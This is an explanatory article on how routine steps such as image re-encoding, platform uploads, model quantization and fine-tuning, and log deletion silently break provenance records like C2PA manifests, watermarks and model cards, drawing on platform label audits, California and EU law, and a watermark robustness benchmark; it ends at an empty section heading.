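# How routine processing destroys accountability records in AI pipelines

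## What accountability records are and how processing breaks them

An accountability record is evidence that lets other people establish later where a digital item came from, what happened to it, how it performed in tests or who was responsible for it. AI systems produce and depend on many such records. For example, an image generator attaches a signed note to a picture stating that a model made it, a developer publishes a page on a model's training data and licence, and a company keeps a log of what its AI agent did on a given day. Forgers can attack these records, but routine processing can also break them. People who compress a video, shrink a model to fit on a laptop or let a server delete its oldest logs on schedule can break a record without meaning any harm, and often without knowing it was there.

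### The records and the people who use them

Pictures, video and sound have the most developed records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, specifies the *manifest*, a signed block of origin and edit history that a camera, an editing program or an AI generator attaches to a media file. A *watermark* is a hidden signal in the content itself that a detector can find later. A *content fingerprint* is a compact code that software computes from the picture or sound, without altering it, and looks up in a registry. News desks can use these records to judge footage from strangers, and online platforms use fingerprints to recognise known illegal images.

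Governments have begun to rely on these records too. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists laws in the EU, China, South Korea and California that require labels or hidden marks on AI output. From January 2027, the Californian act will also require large platforms to retain provenance data in a recognised format where technically feasible. That duty applies to careless removal of the data at least as much as to forgery.

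The records for models and datasets are kept in their documentation. On Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, a *model card* describes what a model is for, how its makers trained it and on what terms others may use it, and a metadata field can name its parent model. Anyone who builds on somebody else's model depends on these entries. The same page often includes safety test results, such as how often the model complies with harmful requests, which a company can read when deciding whether to deploy the model.

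Logs record events over time. Regulators increasingly ask what evidence informed a decision and whether the organisation can prove that the record of it is intact. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident log, gives three examples: auditors searching large sets of transactions, banks using AI in credit and fraud work, and health organisations deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance.

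### Hashes and signatures

Many of these records depend on two cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short code that software computes from the exact bytes of a file. NIST, the US standards institute, specifies hash functions for this. With these functions, any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code.

A *digital signature* ties a hash to a signer. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer hashes the data and feeds the result into a signing algorithm along with a private key that only the signer holds. The recipient hashes the received data with the same function and checks the result against the signature, using a public key that anyone may know. If the check passes, the holder of the private key signed exactly this data and nobody has changed it since. The check does not show that the data is true.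 Similarly, a valid C2PA manifest is well formed, free from tampering and traceable to a trusted signer, but its contents may still be wrong (C2PA, 2025).

A manifest contains assertions (statements such as "created" or "edited"), a claim that connects the assertions to the signer, and a signature over the claim. It must also include a *hard binding*, which is a hash of the media file's bytes. The signature protects the manifest and the hash connects the manifest to the file, so either check can fail while the other passes.

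### Four ways to modify a model

A model consists mostly of weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. *Quantization* stores these numbers at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory and computation. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on new data. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) gives a common recipe, which starts with a base model's weights B and adds a scaled share of what each fine-tuned version Wᵢ changed, producing B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B). *Distillation* trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns the teacher's behaviour without copying its weights.

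Any of these steps produces a weight file with a new hash, but how much the weights change varies widely. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares the weights of two models by an angle, which is 0 for identical models and close to 1.57 (a right angle) for unrelated ones. In tests on small open models, 8-bit quantization moved a model by 0.020, 4-bit by 0.258 and 3-bit by 0.528, while a short fine-tune of 100 steps moved it by only 0.018. By this measure, a 4-bit copy is almost as far from the original as the instruction-following version of one tested model is from its base version (about 0.29, going by Ritch's figures). The angle describes weights and not behaviour, so a large angle is a reason to check whether an old test score still holds, but it cannot settle the question.

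Such measures fail to detect distillation. Llama-3.2-1B was made from Llama-3.1-8B by pruning, which cuts parts out of a model, followed by long distillation, yet Ritch's method gave the pair a score of 1.565, which would indicate unrelated models. Documentation can also miss distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, counted a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights, which excludes models that learned only from another model's answers.

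### One scheme for all of them

A record *r* makes a claim *c* about an item *x*, which may be a photograph, a dataset, a model or an event. A check *V(r, x)* tests the *binding*, the link between record and item, and either passes or fails. A processing step *T* turns *x* into *T(x)*, such as a re-encoded photograph, a quantized model or a summarized log. Someone who holds *T(x)* and wants to rely on *r* faces one of four outcomes.

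| Outcome | Does *r* reach the person checking? | Check *V(r, T(x))* | Is *c* true of *T(x)*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact record | yes | passes | yes |
| Reported failure | yes | fails, with an error | perhaps |
| Silent loss | no | cannot run | perhaps |
| Stale record | yes | passes, or no check exists | no |

A watermark is an intact record if a detector can still find it after mild compression and what it indicates about the picture is still true. A hash mismatch is a reported failure, because C2PA software that finds a manifest at odds with its picture records an error code such as "assertion.dataHash.mismatch". Someone still has to check for that code. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests*, a page for programmers, warns that a function may return no error even though validation failed, because the failure codes go into a separate list.

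C2PA's guidance for implementers notes that social media platforms may routinely remove or corrupt metadata when they make resized or lower-quality versions of a picture. The viewer then gets an image with no manifest and no sign that it ever had one. Model documentation is often missing too. The parent-model field on Hugging Face is optional and nobody verifies it, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. That figure combines models that lost the information, models that never had it, and models that have no parent. Loss probably plays a part, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees across 1.86 million models, found that model cards get shorter from parent to descendant.

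A record can become stale when a model is fine-tuned. Suppose a laboratory tests a model and publishes a low rate of harmful answers. Another developer fine-tunes the model on customer-service chats and copies the original model card. Ritch notes that fine-tuning can change or remove alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. The new model's card still reports the old score, and no one checks it against the new weights.

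A reported failure takes time to investigate and is often a false alarm, but the person checking at least learns that a record exists, that something has changed and, from the signature, whom to ask. Silent loss provides none of this information. Suppose 5% of pictures start out with a manifest and platforms strip nine in ten of those. About 4.5% of the pictures that arrive without a manifest once had one. A viewer would have guessed 5% before looking, so the missing manifest is almost no evidence of whether the picture ever had one. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, object to the label "no credential" for this reason. It groups together files that never had a record, files that lost one and files whose record is no longer valid, which casts suspicion on honest material and makes evasion easy.

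Stale records are arguably worse, because a passing check ends the enquiry. They also spoil the statistics. Jia and colleagues define the survival of a signal as a probability over the transformations that a file is likely to meet on its route:

Pr[ *V(r, T(x))* passes | *V(r, x)* passed ]

This formula omits the claim *c*, so a stale record counts as a success, and a survival rate of 90% could include any number of stale records. To address this, the review recommends also measuring continuity, which is whether the recovered signal still supports the same claim about the same part of the file.

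Whether a change breaks a binding depends on the kind of binding. A hard binding fails when any byte it covers changes, so it gives many false alarms but few stale records. A *soft binding*, which uses a watermark or content fingerprint, is designed to tolerate change, so it may also tolerate a change that matters. A record bound to its item only by name, like the copied safety score, never fails, even when the item changes.

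There is a reasonable case against showing every failure to everyone. Young and colleagues advise developers of public validation tools to consider displaying only high-confidence results, since people may trust weaker ones too much. They also advise that forensic investigators keep access to the rest. But if a tool follows this advice by displaying nothing, its ordinary users won't know that a failure was reported.

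### A photograph saved again

Saving a file once can lead to any of the four outcomes. For example, a news agency might put a watermark into the pixels of a photograph, sign a manifest for the finished file and write a log entry about it. A web editor later saves the file at JPEG quality 40 so that the page loads faster. The compression discards fine detail. The picture looks much the same, but the file's bytes and hash have changed.

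The editor's software determines what happens to the signature. If the program copies the old manifest into the new file, the signature still verifies because the claim it covers is unchanged, but the hard binding fails and a validator reports the mismatch. If the program does not support manifests and drops the block, both the signature and the text it signed are lost without warning.

The watermark is more likely to survive. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, tested four watermark detectors on 2,000 pictures, half of them AI-generated and watermarked. The strongest method, Smoothed StegaStamp, had an accuracy of 1.00 at JPEG quality 40 and 0.99 at quality 20. Two weaker methods fell to 0.88 (Tree-Ring) and 0.72 (Stable Signature) at quality 20. Because unmarked pictures made up half the set and almost never set off a false alarm, an accuracy of 0.72 means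 that the detector missed roughly 56% of the marked ones. It classified those as having no watermark, so the loss was again silent. The two weaker methods work only on the output of one image generator, whereas StegaStamp alters finished pixels and so also suits the agency's photograph.

The log entry has not changed by a single character, and it remains a true statement about the old file. If it identifies that file by hash, anyone who hashes the new version and searches the log will find nothing. If it identifies the file by name, and the web editor saved over the original, the entry leads straight to a picture that it does not describe. The first is a silent loss and the second a stale record, and all that separates them is the choice of identifier. (Whether the log still holds the entry at all is another matter.)

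### Routine processing and attack

Routine processing means any step that somebody takes for ordinary reasons, without regard to the record. An attacker may take the same step, but chooses it because it defeats the check. C2PA's guidance gives an example of each. In the first, a news photograph loses its manifest when a social platform resizes it. In the second, a man strips the manifest from an old video of civil unrest and attaches his own to pass the footage off as recent. Jia and colleagues distinguish routine processing from attacks by why someone selected the operation and what they knew about the verifier. They warn that mixing the two in one test yields "a robustness number that describes neither deployment nor security".

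A routine test measures how often the check passes on average across the steps that files usually go through, but an attacker needs only one step that makes it fail and can search for it. A method can score 0.99 on the routine test even if such a step exists for every picture.

Besides ordinary compression, noise and blur, Guo and colleagues tried attacks by someone who knows exactly how the detector works and computes tiny pixel changes to fool it. With changes to each pixel value capped at 0.01, every detector tested this way missed every AI-generated image. That includes Smoothed StegaStamp, which has a mathematical guarantee, but only against changes below a set size. The informed attacks were also more effective at forgery. With a cap of 0.005, they made unmarked images look watermarked every time, while ordinary processing hardly ever did.

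A record's strength against attack does not predict whether it will survive routine processing. The hard binding is about the best defence there is against a doctored photograph, because nobody can feasibly alter the picture and keep its hash, but it does not survive one ordinary save. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, notes that research on secure logging has long treated the log as a target, and cites Schneier and Kelsey's work on protecting audit records on a machine that an intruder later takes over. Cryptography of this kind can expose the intruder's edits, but it does not stop a scheduled script from deleting the whole file after thirty days, as the administrator intended.

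## Signed media metadata after re-encoding and upload

Any validator can detect changes to a signed picture or the text of its manifest, but deleting the whole manifest leaves no evidence. C2PA's *Security Considerations*, a companion to the technical specification, acknowledges that the standard "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of manifests. Newspapers, content delivery networks and social platforms all run software that deletes manifests, often because nobody changed the default setting.

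### How software builds a manifest

Suppose an image generator has saved a new illustration as a PNG file. The software signs it in five steps.

1. It writes the assertions. One might state that an AI model created the picture, and another might name the program.
2. It hashes the file and stores the result as a further assertion, which is the hard binding. The hash has to skip the space set aside for the manifest, since a block of data can't contain a hash of itself.
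3. It writes the claim, which refers to all the assertions, including the hard binding.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list connects that key to the program or device that did the signing, and a time-stamp from a trusted service can show when.
5. It places the finished manifest in a *manifest store*, a container that can hold several manifests, and writes the store into the file.

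The manifest store normally sits next to the picture data and does not change the pixels. A PNG file is a series of blocks called chunks, and a viewer can usually display the picture from just the header, the pixel data and the end marker. The manifest store is in an extra chunk that a viewer can skip, so old software can open signed files. But a program can also leave the store out of a new copy without anybody noticing, because the picture looks the same. The standard allows a store outside the file too, for example on a server.

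An editing program that supports the standard adds its own manifest to the store and keeps the older ones as history. Only the newest, the *active manifest*, has a binding that a validator can check against the current bytes. Manifests can refer to one another, and C2PA is designed to expose the removal of a single manifest from the store, but removing the whole store leaves an ordinary PNG.

A validator checks whether it can parse the file ("well-formed" in C2PA's terms), whether the hashes and signature match ("valid"), and whether the certificate leads back to an authority on the trust list ("trusted"). C2PA advises validators not to show manifest data to the public if any part of the content fails a check. This keeps a forger's statements from readers, but it also hides the manifest data of a picture that was resized without intent to deceive. Unless the program also displays the error,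 viewers can't tell that the resized picture was ever signed.

### From a newspaper's server to a social feed

A newspaper now downloads the illustration to run with an article, and the manifest may not survive the import. In Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact*, an engineer from a North American newsroom describes trouble with C2PA at every step, beginning with import software that stripped manifests until the newsroom persuaded the vendor to fix it. The engineer spoke anonymously at a June 2026 workshop that also led to Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line*, a report on verification in journalism. The engineer's account can't show how common the fault is, but it shows that a newsroom can lose manifests even when it wants them and pays for the software.

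Next, the newspaper's content management system makes smaller versions for phones, tablets and search results. The original hard binding cannot match these versions, as with any re-saved picture. What happens to the manifest depends on how the software writes the new file.

| What the software does | Manifest in the new file | What a validator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the file byte for byte | The original | A valid manifest |
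| Re-encodes the picture and drops metadata | None | Nothing to check (silent loss) |
| Re-encodes the picture and copies metadata | The original | A hash mismatch (reported failure) |
| Re-encodes the picture and signs the result | A new one | A valid manifest, if it trusts the new signer |

The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, tells publishers to make sure that every size of an image has a signature (IPTC, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials*). C2PA's guidance for implementers, however, recommends creating manifests as infrequently as possible, at significant moments such as creation or export, because each one needs a signature and perhaps a call to an online service. Both recommendations are reasonable, but a busy site can't fully follow both. If it publishes 200 pictures a day in six sizes, signing every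 size takes 1,200 signatures instead of 200.

Converting the file to another format can also remove the manifest. PNG, JPEG and WebP files each store extra data differently, so a converter has to recognise the manifest store and move it to the right place in the new file. A converter that copies only the pixel data will leave the manifest out.

The converted file then goes to a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that keep copies of a site's files close to its readers. Many CDNs re-encode images to reduce their file size. IPTC notes that publishers can configure most CDN tools to preserve metadata, or C2PA metadata in particular. That setting is worth switching on, but if the CDN still re-encodes the image, the manifest will no longer match the image's bytes. IPTC's crawler, Metawatch, looks for manifests in images on the web. Its results page, *C2PA content credentials*, lists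 one image whose signature verified but whose bytes had changed after signing. IPTC says that a CDN typically causes this, but it doesn't trace the cause for that image.

Finally, a reader posts the picture to a social platform. LinkedIn reads the manifest when a user uploads an image and, if the manifest is valid, puts a small "cr" pin on the image. Clicking the pin shows which tool made the picture and who owns the signing certificate. But according to IPTC's FAQ, the copy that LinkedIn displays has no manifest, so anyone who saves that copy to check or repost it elsewhere has an unsigned file. Readers on LinkedIn therefore have to trust the platform's account of the manifest, although a digital signature is meant to let them check a file without trusting whoever delivered it.

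A similar loss may happen in ChatGPT. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user describes uploading a signed PNG that OpenAI's verification page accepted. Inside the chat, the file appeared to contain only the header, pixel data and end marker. This is one person's unconfirmed observation, and it relies partly on ChatGPT's description of the file.

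### Why software strips metadata

IPTC describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design". It argues that many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons, and that forcing the data to persist could harm compatibility and take control away from users.

File size is the most mundane of these reasons. Sites make small copies so that pages load quickly, and a browser doesn't need the manifest to display the picture. The extra data hardly matters on a full-size photograph, but on a thumbnail of a few kilobytes, a signed block with its certificates can be as large as the picture, and the store grows with each signed edit. Since the standard permits external stores, sites could save this space by moving the manifest elsewhere instead of destroying it.

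Privacy is a more serious reason for platforms to strip metadata. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a World Privacy Forum review, points out that cameras and media software built on the standard can automatically record a picture's precise location and details about its creator. Someone who photographs their child at home, or a protest in a police state, has good reason to want that information removed before the picture goes online. A platform that strips all metadata from every upload protects these people even if they don't know what metadata is.

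Software that a person set up long before, for another purpose, can also create this danger. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled production software because her international distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country in the standard fields when she installed it. Later she films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage anonymously to investigative reporters. If the software has written her details into the manifest, they could expose her unless a CDN or another program strips them before the footage reaches someone who could identify her.

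C2PA lets an editor *redact* a sensitive assertion, such as a location. The new manifest records the removal and keeps the rest of the history. In principle this settles much of the conflict, but IPTC says many tools don't yet implement redaction well. For now, IPTC recommends that news publishers use "clean slate stamping", which means deleting all existing C2PA metadata at publication and signing a new manifest that contains only what the publisher will vouch for. This protects sources but removes the signed link back to the camera, so readers get a valid manifest with an incomplete history.

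Some of the conflict would remain even if every tool handled redaction perfectly. IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly of Getty Images, who argues that completely anonymous material cannot be verified as authentic because nobody can prove where it came from. He suggests that creators prove their identity to a trusted intermediary, such as a news organisation, which then signs publicly. This works for the filmmaker if she has a newsroom she trusts, but a witness who posts directly to a platform has no intermediary.

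C2PA says its goal is opt-in adoption, so nobody would have to sign anything, but Kaye and Dixon doubt that this is enough to answer the privacy objection. They warn that products built on the standard could override its privacy guidance, and that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself count against a picture. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA recognises that the technology could reduce people's control over personal information and suppress speech. IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. If that happens, a witness who strips a manifest for safety will look like a liar, and anyone who opts out will risk being disbelieved.

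The case for stripping metadata is strong for a location, which can get someone arrested, and weak for a statement that an AI model made the picture, which identifies nobody. But one signature covers both, so if a platform just cuts out the location, the manifest will fail its checks. To keep the AI statement, the platform has to redact the location and sign a new manifest, which is more work than deleting everything.

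### Two audits of AI labels

Platforms that promise to label AI-generated posts rely heavily on metadata, so outsiders can check their labels for signs of whether the metadata works. Over three weeks in 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its October report found that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own built-in tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

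A label can fail to appear because the generator never wrote any metadata, something removed it during upload, the platform didn't read it, or the platform read it and displayed nothing. The result therefore doesn't mean that 67% of the metadata was lost. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases, the platform receives the metadata intact but doesn't show it to the public.

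In March 2026, Indicator reported a second audit. Its reporter created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then compared the results with the kind of metadata each generator writes. OpenAI and Google record that a picture is AI-generated in a C2PA manifest. Meta AI uses the same vocabulary but records this in an ordinary IPTC photo-metadata field, Digital Source Type.

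| Platform | AI content that it labelled | Whose output it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some from Meta |

The two platforms that scored 67% came close to labelling every post from two companies' tools and none from the third's. A platform that did exactly that would score about 67% if each company's tools produced about a third of the test posts. LinkedIn's missing labels have little to do with damaged files. The manifests from OpenAI and Google evidently arrived, because LinkedIn acted on them. Meta's field was very probably there too, since Pinterest found it, but LinkedIn seems not to look for it. Pinterest looks for both kinds of metadata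 but still missed Google's. IPTC attributes this miss to Google's more complex version of the C2PA assertions.

Instagram's result is harder to explain. IPTC infers that Instagram reads the ordinary metadata field and ignores C2PA, which would account for the missing labels on Google's and OpenAI's pictures. But if a third of the 105 images came from Meta AI, Instagram labelled fewer than half of the pictures made with its parent company's tool. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared. The metadata could have been lost before Instagram read it, for example if a phone passed the app a re-encoded copy, but Indicator's totals don't show how often that happened.

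According to IPTC's July 2026 FAQ, TikTok automatically labels uploads whose C2PA metadata declares AI generation. But in the October audit it labelled no AI videos from outside tools, and in March it labelled only about a third. The FAQ and these results could both be accurate if TikTok reads only some versions of the metadata, or if some files lose their manifests before TikTok checks them.

IPTC recommends that generators write both ordinary photo metadata and a C2PA manifest to improve the chance that a platform will find one. As Young and colleagues explain, ordinary photo metadata has no signature, so anyone can edit it without leaving a trace. It also has no hash that a resize could break. If a converter copies it into a smaller version of the image, an "AI-generated" label remains readable and true, whereas a C2PA manifest with the same label would fail validation. The unsigned metadata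 is more useful for routinely labeling honest uploads, but nearly worthless in a dispute about who made a picture.

Neither audit measured how many manifests remained in the files that platforms sent back out. LinkedIn shared the top score in March, yet the copies it displays contain no manifest. To measure preservation, an auditor would have to upload signed files, download the copies other users receive and run a validator on them. Young and colleagues urge platforms to let users download the complete manifest or explore it in other tools. In particular, they urge platforms to preserve details of where in the picture someone made an edit, which a label that only says "AI" would omit even if it always appeared.

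### How many published images have a manifest

Metawatch fetches images that are already online, rather than posting test images, and looks for a manifest in each. By July 2026 it had found 15 manifests in 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on the website of IPTC, which signs every image attached to its blog posts. The other eleven were on news sites in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. Without IPTC's images, the share falls to about 0.16%.

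This figure combines adoption and loss. If *a* is the share of images that had a manifest at some point and *s* is the share of those whose manifest reached the published file, then Metawatch measures only the product:

*a* × *s* = 0.0022

The crawl found manifests in 0.22% of the images. The share that originally had one would be the same if every manifest survived, but 2.2% if publishing systems stripped nine in ten. The count is even consistent with every photographer signing and almost every website deleting the manifest. Low adoption must explain a good part of the low count, since cameras and programs that sign are still fairly new, but the crawl doesn't measure how much.

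Six of the images had OpenAI's certificate, four had IPTC's, three had Adobe's and two had Canva's. None had a camera maker's certificate, although Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony all sell cameras that support C2PA. The largest group in this small sample therefore came from OpenAI's software and kept its manifests through a news site's publishing system, perhaps without anyone there knowing about them. Camera manifests may be absent because few photographers use the feature, because publishers deliberately strip them to protect sources, or because photographs go through more editing before publication.

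Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid, one was the mismatch described earlier, and one had an expired certificate. Metawatch counts only manifests that are still present, so 87% is the share of those manifests that were valid, not the share that survive publication. Publishing systems routinely re-encode images, and if they usually copied the manifest across, mismatches should be common among the manifests that remain, but Metawatch found only one. Either most signed images in the sample avoided re-encoding, or re-encoding usually removes the manifest. The second explanation seems likely for many sites, though 15 images are too few to confirm it.

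The expired certificate shows that a manifest can fail even if nobody touches the file. C2PA says validators can keep checking a manifest indefinitely after its credentials expire, and it relies on trusted time-stamps to establish that the signature was made while the credentials were valid. IPTC says recent versions of the specification added a requirement for secure time-stamps after problems with earlier versions. If a picture is signed without such a time-stamp, its manifest stops validating when the certificate expires, and the operators of the site that hosts it may not know.

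### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. It does not require a newspaper or platform that later handles an image to preserve the mark. According to IPTC, the code of practice that accompanies the rule recommends using a watermark alongside C2PA metadata, so that one can survive if a converter removes the other.

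California regulates both the providers whose AI systems generate media and the platforms where it is uploaded. Its AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942, applies to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. AB 853 later delayed the act's start to August 2, 2026, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. Providers must offer a free tool that detects their own output. The California Legislature's *AB 853* also requires them to put a hidden disclosure in that output that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A manifest alone could hardly meet that standard, since saving the file in a program that doesn't preserve the manifest removes it. Providers face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, according to a California Senate analysis.

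From January 1, 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* requires large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and let users inspect it. Platforms can do this in their own interface, through a download with the data attached, or through a link to another site or application. A California Assembly analysis defines large online platforms as social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million unique monthly users.

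Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*, a large platform may not "knowingly strip" standards-compliant provenance data or digital signatures, and the ban applies only "to the extent technically feasible". Summaries tend to omit these limits. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label*, for instance, describes the rule as a requirement that large platforms not strip standards-compliant provenance data. A platform might argue that it did not knowingly strip manifests if an old image library dropped them without anyone deciding that it should. That argument looks weak for files in which the platform has just detected a manifest, as the same section requires.

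The law also addresses privacy by protecting only "system provenance data". The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* defines this as data that cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user and that concerns either the device, system or service that generated the content or the content's authenticity. A platform may therefore delete the filmmaker's name but should retain the statement that an AI tool made a picture. This matches the distinction between dangerous and harmless assertions, but it depends on platforms being able to separate the two. In a C2PA manifest, they can do so only by redacting and signing again. If a platform says it can't do this, a court may have to decide what "technically feasible" means.

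A platform that shrinks a picture and copies the manifest into the new file seems to comply with the section's wording, because it has stripped nothing, but validators will report a mismatch. This is still better for users than losing the manifest without any warning. However, if the interface follows C2PA's advice and hides manifests that fail validation, few users will learn that a signed original exists.

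Another California bill, AB 2713, would forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping system provenance data or a digital signature from content that a user downloads, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. This would bear directly on the practices of platforms like LinkedIn, which shows provenance on its own page but leaves it out of downloaded copies.

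## Recovering a lost media record with watermarks and fingerprints

A picture saved from LinkedIn has no manifest, but the manifest may still exist on a server. Software can find it through a soft binding, which is a watermark or content fingerprint that links the picture to the manifest. Someone has to set up this link before the picture loses its manifest, and even then a lookup can fail or return the wrong manifest.

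### How a lookup works

With a watermark, the publisher hides a key in the pixels or sound before release and stores the manifest in a repository under that key. Software that later receives a copy without its manifest reads the key and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the repository. With a fingerprint, the publisher computes a code from the content and stores it in a registry next to the manifest. The software computes the same kind of code from its copy, and the registry returns the closest entry if the match is close enough.

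| | Watermark | Content fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publisher embeds a key | Nothing |
| Before the lookup | Publisher stores the manifest under the key | Publisher stores the code and the manifest |
| Older archives | Copies already in circulation have no key | Publisher can register any file it still has |
| During the lookup | Software reads the key from the copy | Registry compares the copy with its entries |

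Neither watermarks nor fingerprints can recover a manifest that was stored only inside the file. If a camera signs a photograph without sending the manifest anywhere, there is no other copy to look up.

Even when a lookup recovers the manifest, the check usually fails, because the manifest's hard binding matches only the original file and C2PA does not allow a soft binding to replace it. The lookup does make the loss visible. The viewer learns that a signed original exists and who signed it, but still has to judge whether the copy shows the same thing.

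### A benchmark of methods that companies may use

Researchers had mostly tested watermarks and fingerprints separately before *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) put both through the same alterations. All three authors work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops content-provenance software. They report that the company made none of the tested methods and did not constrain their choice of methods or what they reported. They published their scripts and results so others can check the work.

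The benchmark ranks a method only if its licences permit commercial use of both the code and the trained weights. For fingerprints, it also requires that the developers did not train the weights on data restricted to non-commercial use. Other methods appear only for reference or not at all. "Best" here therefore means the best method that a company may ship, and the strongest image fingerprinting methods do not qualify.

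Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 12 watermarking methods, many at several strengths, on 85 images, 46 audio clips and six short videos. They applied 32 routine transformations, such as compression, resizing and cropping. To qualify for the ranking, a watermark had to keep at least 95% of its bits after a common compression step (JPEG at quality 75, MP3 at 128 kb/s or H.264 at a typical setting), both on average and on the worst group of test items. The fingerprint tests cover 35 methods and an image registry with 98,985 entries.

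C2PA's list of approved soft-binding algorithms had 53 entries in September 2026. Only nine were fingerprints, and one of those, the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), was the only open standard for several media types. Another was a cryptographic hash, which is an odd choice because a soft binding should survive changes to the file, and editing a file changes its hash.

### Reading an image watermark

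PixelSeal, which hides 256 bits in a picture, had the best combined score for images at a strength of 0.15. After JPEG compression at quality 75, its decoder read 98.8% of the bits correctly. Every image passed the *expected-payload test*, in which the verifier already knows the key and counts how many bits match it. But all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of the images.

These results are compatible because a single wrong bit spoils an exact reading, and an accuracy of 0.988 leaves an average of about three wrong bits per picture. If each bit failed independently, only 0.988²⁵⁶, or about 4.5%, of the pictures would have no wrong bits. The actual share is much higher, so the errors must cluster in some of the pictures. The expected-payload test tolerates far more damage because it requires only 167 of the 256 bits to match, which random bits do less than once in a million tries.

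That test suits a verifier confirming that a picture is one particular registered item. Someone who has lost the manifest doesn't know which key to expect, so 31.8% is closer to the success rate they would see. One remedy is error correction. TrustMark transmits 100 bits, of which 61 hold the key and 35 repair errors, and at default strength it returned the exact key for every image after the same compression. Raising PixelSeal's strength to 0.2 also helped, increasing its exact readings to 76.5% but reducing picture quality somewhat.

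A registry could also compare an imperfect reading with every key it holds and require closer agreement. With a threshold of 200 matching bits, random bits would match a given key with a probability below 10⁻¹⁸, low enough to make a false match unlikely even among billions of keys. The test pictures averaged only three wrong bits, so at most about 6% of them could have missed that threshold. The benchmark did not test this method for images, but it looks like an easy way to recover most of the keys that exact reading misses.

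Cropping does more damage than compression. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped images to half their width and height, leaving a quarter of the picture, the decoders for TrustMark and Video Seal got 0.510 and 0.503 of bits correct, about what guessing would give. PixelSeal got 0.826 and Watermark Anything (WAM) got 0.964. WAM tolerates cropping because its decoder maps which pixels are marked and can read a message from a small area, but that message has only 32 bits. TrustMark was already close to guessing (0.598) when the crop kept 70% of the width and height, so a picture editor who trims a photograph to its main subject could easily destroy the key.

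Watermarks are also harder to recover from small images. At a strength of 0.125, PixelSeal passed the 95% threshold on average but fell short on a set of 768×512 photographs, which have fewer pixels to carry each bit. A publisher that watermarks small web versions would need a higher strength than one that watermarks full-size originals.

### Sound and video

The AudioSeal watermark has a base version and a streaming version. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the two performed almost identically after MP3 compression, with about 99.7% of bits correct for each. They also converted the audio to a sampling rate of 8 kHz and back, much as an old telephone line would. After that, the base version still had 99.9% of its bits correct, but the streaming version had only 50.5%, about what random guessing would produce.

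Sound sampled at 8 kHz can hold only frequencies below 4 kHz. The base version puts most of its mark below 2 kHz, but the streaming version puts most of its own between about 4 and 6 kHz, which conversion to 8 kHz sampling removes. At half strength, the streaming version gave slightly better speech quality. A broadcaster that compared the two only on sound quality and how well the mark survives MP3 compression would probably choose the streaming version, and then lose the key whenever a clip went through a phone call.

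In the video tests, PixelSeal and Video Seal each fell below the 95% threshold on one clip at their default strength of 0.2, but both passed on every clip at 0.4. Increasing the strength further does not always help. After H.264 compression, Video Seal recovered 95.4% of its bits at a strength of 1.1, compared with 100.0% at 0.4. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that the codec damages strong watermarks and that the detector was not trained on watermarks that strong. The tests used only six clips, so the results are weak evidence about other videos.

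### Finding a fingerprint in a registry

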